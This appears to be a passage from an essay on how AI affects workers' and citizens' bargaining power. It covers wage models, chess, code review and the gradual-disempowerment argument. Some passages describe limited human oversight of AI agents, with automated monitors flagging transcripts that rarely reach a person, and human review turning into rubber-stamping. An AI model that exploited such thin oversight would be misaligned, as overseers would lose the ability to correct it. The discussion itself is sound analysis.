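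*A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* points out that a model with web search can answer questions nobody prepared for from voters comparing candidates, and adjust to what each voter already knows. It also warns that the model may invent facts or show political bias, which the toolkit tries to limit through explicit instructions. The paper describes a design and does not yet provide evidence that it helps voters choose better.

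An AI assistant can inform people and also narrow the range of their opinions. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether a policy would raise rents, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all accept the answer of an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is much better informed, but the majority is now right only 90 per cent of the time, because all the voters are wrong whenever the assistant is.

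Real voters' mistakes were never independent, since people watch the same news and listen to the same friends, so 98 per cent overstates how well the electorate would do without AI. In a town where everyone had relied on one bad newspaper, the shared assistant would be a clear improvement. But rival newspapers and campaigns err in different directions. Voters could keep some of that protection by using assistants from different companies, unless the companies trained their models on much the same text and the models made much the same mistakes.

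## Whether augmented workers keep their bargaining power

Employers and workers depend on each other. By Emerson's principle, a translator has power over her agency to the extent that it depends on her. AI could increase that power by making her work more valuable, or reduce it by giving the agency another way to get translations.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist, argues in *The Turing Trap* that people's power depends on which kind of AI companies build. People keep their bargaining power at work and in politics when AI lets them do things they could never do before, he says, because employers still need them. But if AI copies what people already do, employers can replace them, leaving them dependent on whoever controls the technology. He named the trap after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's.

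He calls the first use of AI "augmentation" and the second "automation". His definition of augmentation is narrower than Erler and Müller's, which would include an assistant that writes a tenant's whole letter.

Part of the argument is that nobody can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so businesses have had to rely on many people, who can't legally sell the contents of their heads. But a company can own and copy software. Once the agency's software has learned what its translators know, the translators have less to bargain with.

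Brynjolfsson doesn't think redistribution would solve the problem. A fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but people who contributed nothing to production could do little if those in control later decided to give them less.

He points out that technology has mostly augmented workers over the past two centuries. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But he thinks markets give firms too much reason to automate. Putting a machine into an existing task is simpler than redesigning a business, and a firm that dismisses a worker doesn't bear the effects on her family and town.

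One of his examples of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. It calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and little tested, and objects that the idea of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. If Amazon's subcontracted workers do lack bargaining power, a technology can create new products and jobs without giving the people in those jobs much power.

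### When automating one job augments another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that AI built to replace people at one task often augments them at others. London's taxi drivers, for example, spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill. This made it less valuable to the drivers who had it, but helped many other people earn money by driving. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks AI takes over than on whether it automates anything.

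An article from the Rotman School of Management describes jobs that are open only to people with a scarce skill because one of the tasks requires it. If AI takes over that task, people with generic skills can do the rest. More workers then compete for the jobs, but they produce so much more that total labour income rises. If all workers already have the skill, AI doesn't open the jobs to anyone new. Wages can then fall, for instance if the AI is expensive to run, and the article acknowledges that this would resemble a Turing Trap.

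The reply is a good reason not to judge an AI system by whether its designers meant to imitate people. It is less reassuring about bargaining power, because a driver who spent years learning the streets has lost her advantage even if drivers as a whole earn more.

Counts of how people use AI are weak evidence of who benefits. Anthropic classified 52 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Among companies that connect Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of use followed automation patterns, often with the whole task delegated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). The same automated translation might replace a translator or let a small exporter answer foreign customers for the first time.

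### What a worker adds to the AI

In a simple model of bargaining, pay depends on more than output. Suppose the translator produces work worth 100 a day. Without her, the agency would produce 20, and she could earn 30 elsewhere. Together they produce 50 more than they could get separately. If they split this surplus equally, she earns her outside pay of 30 plus 25, or 55.

The agency then introduces AI. The table shows what happens to her wage if the AI works only with her, if it can do most of the work alone, and if it lets a newcomer do nearly as well as she does. In the last case, the newcomer would produce 190 and cost 40, so the agency would have 150 without her.

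| Situation | Output with her | Agency's output without her | What she adds | Her wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 80 | 55 |
| AI that needs her | 200 | 20 | 180 | 105 |
| AI that can work alone | 200 | 160 | 40 | 35 |
| AI that helps a newcomer | 200 | 150, after paying the newcomer | 50 | 40 |

Her wage is always halfway between what she adds and what she could earn elsewhere. Her output doubles in all three cases with AI, but her wage nearly doubles in one and falls in the other two. If the AI's unaided output rose above 170, she would add less than the 30 she could earn elsewhere, and the agency would do better without her.

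AI has augmented both the worker and the newcomer who competes with her, without replacing her. Navigation apps did the same to London's taxi drivers and their competitors.

The example holds her outside pay at 30, but it could fall because rival agencies would probably buy the same AI. If it fell to 10 and she added 40, her wage would be 25. Actual wages also depend on unions, minimum wage laws and custom. The AI's supplier could also take some of the gain by raising its price. Still, her bargaining position depends on what she adds to the AI, and therefore on how long she keeps adding something.

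### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each kind of position and which moves to examine further. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat strong players with a worse one, even when both had computers.

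People still seemed to help nine years later. In a 2014 tournament, teams that included people won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, though these totals don't account for how many of each took part.

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. No single match ended the partnership between players and programs, but a grandmaster who overruled a top program today would usually make its play worse. In correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and consult any program, nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw.

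So people remained useful for perhaps 10 or 20 years after the best machine first beat the best human player. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to improve on an AI's results only where they are better than the AI. It also counts against the hope that AI will keep needing human partners, which Altman's case for merging depends on.

Chess is an unusually easy case for machines, though. The rules never change, the whole position is visible, and each game ends with a clear result. A translator may know things that nobody has written down, such as that a client hates a certain phrase or that a contract has to withstand scrutiny by a hostile lawyer. Even after a program translates better than she does, she might still improve its work for longer than human partners improved the play of chess programs.

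Professional chess players also kept their jobs. Audiences want to watch Magnus Carlsen because he is a person, so a stronger program can't replace him. Some nurses, teachers and musicians may have the same protection, but few people care whether a person translated an appliance manual.

### AI companies and their own researchers

Companies that build AI may be among the first employers to learn how long skilled staff remain indispensable. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's statement that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

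IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The figures are therefore self-reported, and they rely on ratings by Anthropic's own product.

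Human supervision of AI agents is also limited. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Staff presumably also look at the results of work they requested, but they can't follow most of what the agents do.

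METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since examined the company's claims in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this figure is also very uncertain.

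Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

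Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and that its fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the findings in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could speed up further. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers are for now like the translator whose AI needs her. But her wage fell to 35 when the AI's unaided output rose, and the jump in the share of work from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests that a similar rise could come quickly.

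### The people who check the work

Someone has to check the extra work that AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing a program takes eight hours and reviewing it takes two, even instant writing makes the whole job only five times faster.

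The reviewers should have a strong bargaining position, since everyone else has to wait for them. But an employer can also require less human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

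By April 2026 the average developer was producing about twice as many items for review as before. The total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many items to review. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
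| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, but silently approved about twice as many. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, reviewers kept their formal authority, but more of the real authority passed to the software that wrote and checked the code.

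This doesn't seem to have caused obvious mistakes at the company. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss other defects and later maintenance problems. They studied a single company that was enthusiastic about AI, and its developers chose when and how much to use it. But the study shows that a bottleneck may give people less power than they expect, because the employer decides how much checking is enough.

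*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that humans made, and the AI reviewers repeated each other far more often than humans did.

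A journal would therefore lose little by replacing any one reviewer, but a lot by replacing them all. Suppose three reviewers produce a review worth 100. It would be worth 98 if AI replaced one of them and 60 if AI replaced all three. If each bargains alone for half of what she adds, and we ignore outside pay, each gets 1. If they bargain together, they split half of 40, and each gets nearly 7. Emerson made the same point about weaker parties who combine, and it suggests that unions could matter more when AI can replace workers one at a time.

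### Who has gained so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by roughly 30 per cent, while the best agents gained little speed and did slightly worse work. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those who had worked without it for more than six months.

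The assistant had learned partly from the best agents' conversations. Their knowledge was no longer theirs alone, as Brynjolfsson's argument describes, and was now helping colleagues who might compete with them for jobs and promotions. The company didn't pay them extra for it. The study measured productivity, not long-term effects on wages, so we don't know whether the newcomers earned more, the experts earned less or the firm kept most of the gain.

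Evidence on employment is mixed. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work and was much weaker where they use it to augment work, as the Turing Trap would predict. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

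Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had hardly any effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys about chatbots to official records of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2 per cent in the first two years. But most of those workers already had jobs, whereas the American decline affected people trying to get their first one. A firm that needs fewer people will usually stop hiring before it cuts anyone's pay. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain some of the American decline.

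If firms hire fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of people who can check the AI's work. The shortage would help the remaining experts, who would be harder to replace, but not the people who never got the chance to become experts.

AI can also lower the earnings of workers it doesn't replace, if their competitors use it and they don't. Suppose two freelance translators each finish five pages a day at $20 a page, earning $100. One gets an AI assistant and finishes ten pages a day. If competition then lowers the price to $12 a page, she earns $120 and the other earns $60.

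Access is unequal. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. Use rose strongly with a country's income. These figures cover only one company's customers, and people in poorer countries may use other assistants or have jobs in which an assistant is less useful. Some workers in rich countries have the opposite problem and can't choose to work without AI. According to He and colleagues, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

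Workers who lose out to AI may still gain as consumers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that automation lowers prices, sometimes to almost nothing, as with internet search. The translator may pay less for legal advice and software. But lower prices don't give her bargaining power, and her rent is less likely to fall, because AI can't easily make more land in her city.

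### The argument for gradual disempowerment

If most people lost their bargaining power at work, they might lose influence over governments and culture as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them.
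2. Competition will push them to rely on people working with AI, and then increasingly on AI alone.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less ability to make them do so.
4. People's influence will therefore fall, perhaps permanently.

Economic figures give the first premise some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Firms sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere, and over time the economy would shift away from producing what workers want.

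On the second premise, they argue that a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. The software company that let automated review overtake human review is an early example, though it was pursuing a target it had set itself and wasn't close to going out of business.

Trouble in one institution could also spread to others. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues admit that people might remain prosperous for a long time while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. They think that in the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had found more profitable uses for these resources.

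*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the wage example, AI nearly doubles the translator's pay while it still needs her, so if progress stopped at that stage, AI would have strengthened her position. The argument therefore depends on AI eventually doing without people in most important work, as chess programs did, and nobody can yet know whether that will happen.

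Economists also object that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power would be limited and its owners would use it where it was most valuable. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would be unemployed, but a weaker reason to expect wages to hold up. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for the price of a coffee, employers won't pay that person much more than that for the hour.

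Ownership might replace wages as a source of influence. People who held shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds, would receive profits and could vote at shareholders' meetings. But most people own few shares, and shareholders often have little control in practice. They would also depend on the government to protect their property.

Voting is a more serious difficulty for the first premise. Most pensioners don't work, but many democracies pay them generous pensions because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those democracies still depend on workers, who expect to be pensioners one day. They could add that votes matter less if voters rely on AI advisers that somebody else controls. Still, pensioners show that people can keep a lot of political power after employers stop needing them.

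Laws can also preserve a human role directly, for example by requiring a doctor to approve a prescription. The reviewers at the software company show how such a rule could become a formality, with a person approving hundreds of prescriptions an hour. Governments have always needed officials, police and soldiers to carry out their orders, and these people could refuse an order they thought outrageous. If AI did these jobs, fewer people could refuse to help a government break its own laws.

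States that live on oil instead of their citizens' work offer a rough test of the third premise. Many are autocracies, as the argument implies. But Norway, which found large amounts of oil in 1969 and saves much of the income in a public fund, has remained a democracy. Norway is an imperfect test because it also taxes and needs its workers. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, which suggests that people who want lasting political rights would do well to secure them while employers and governments still need their work.
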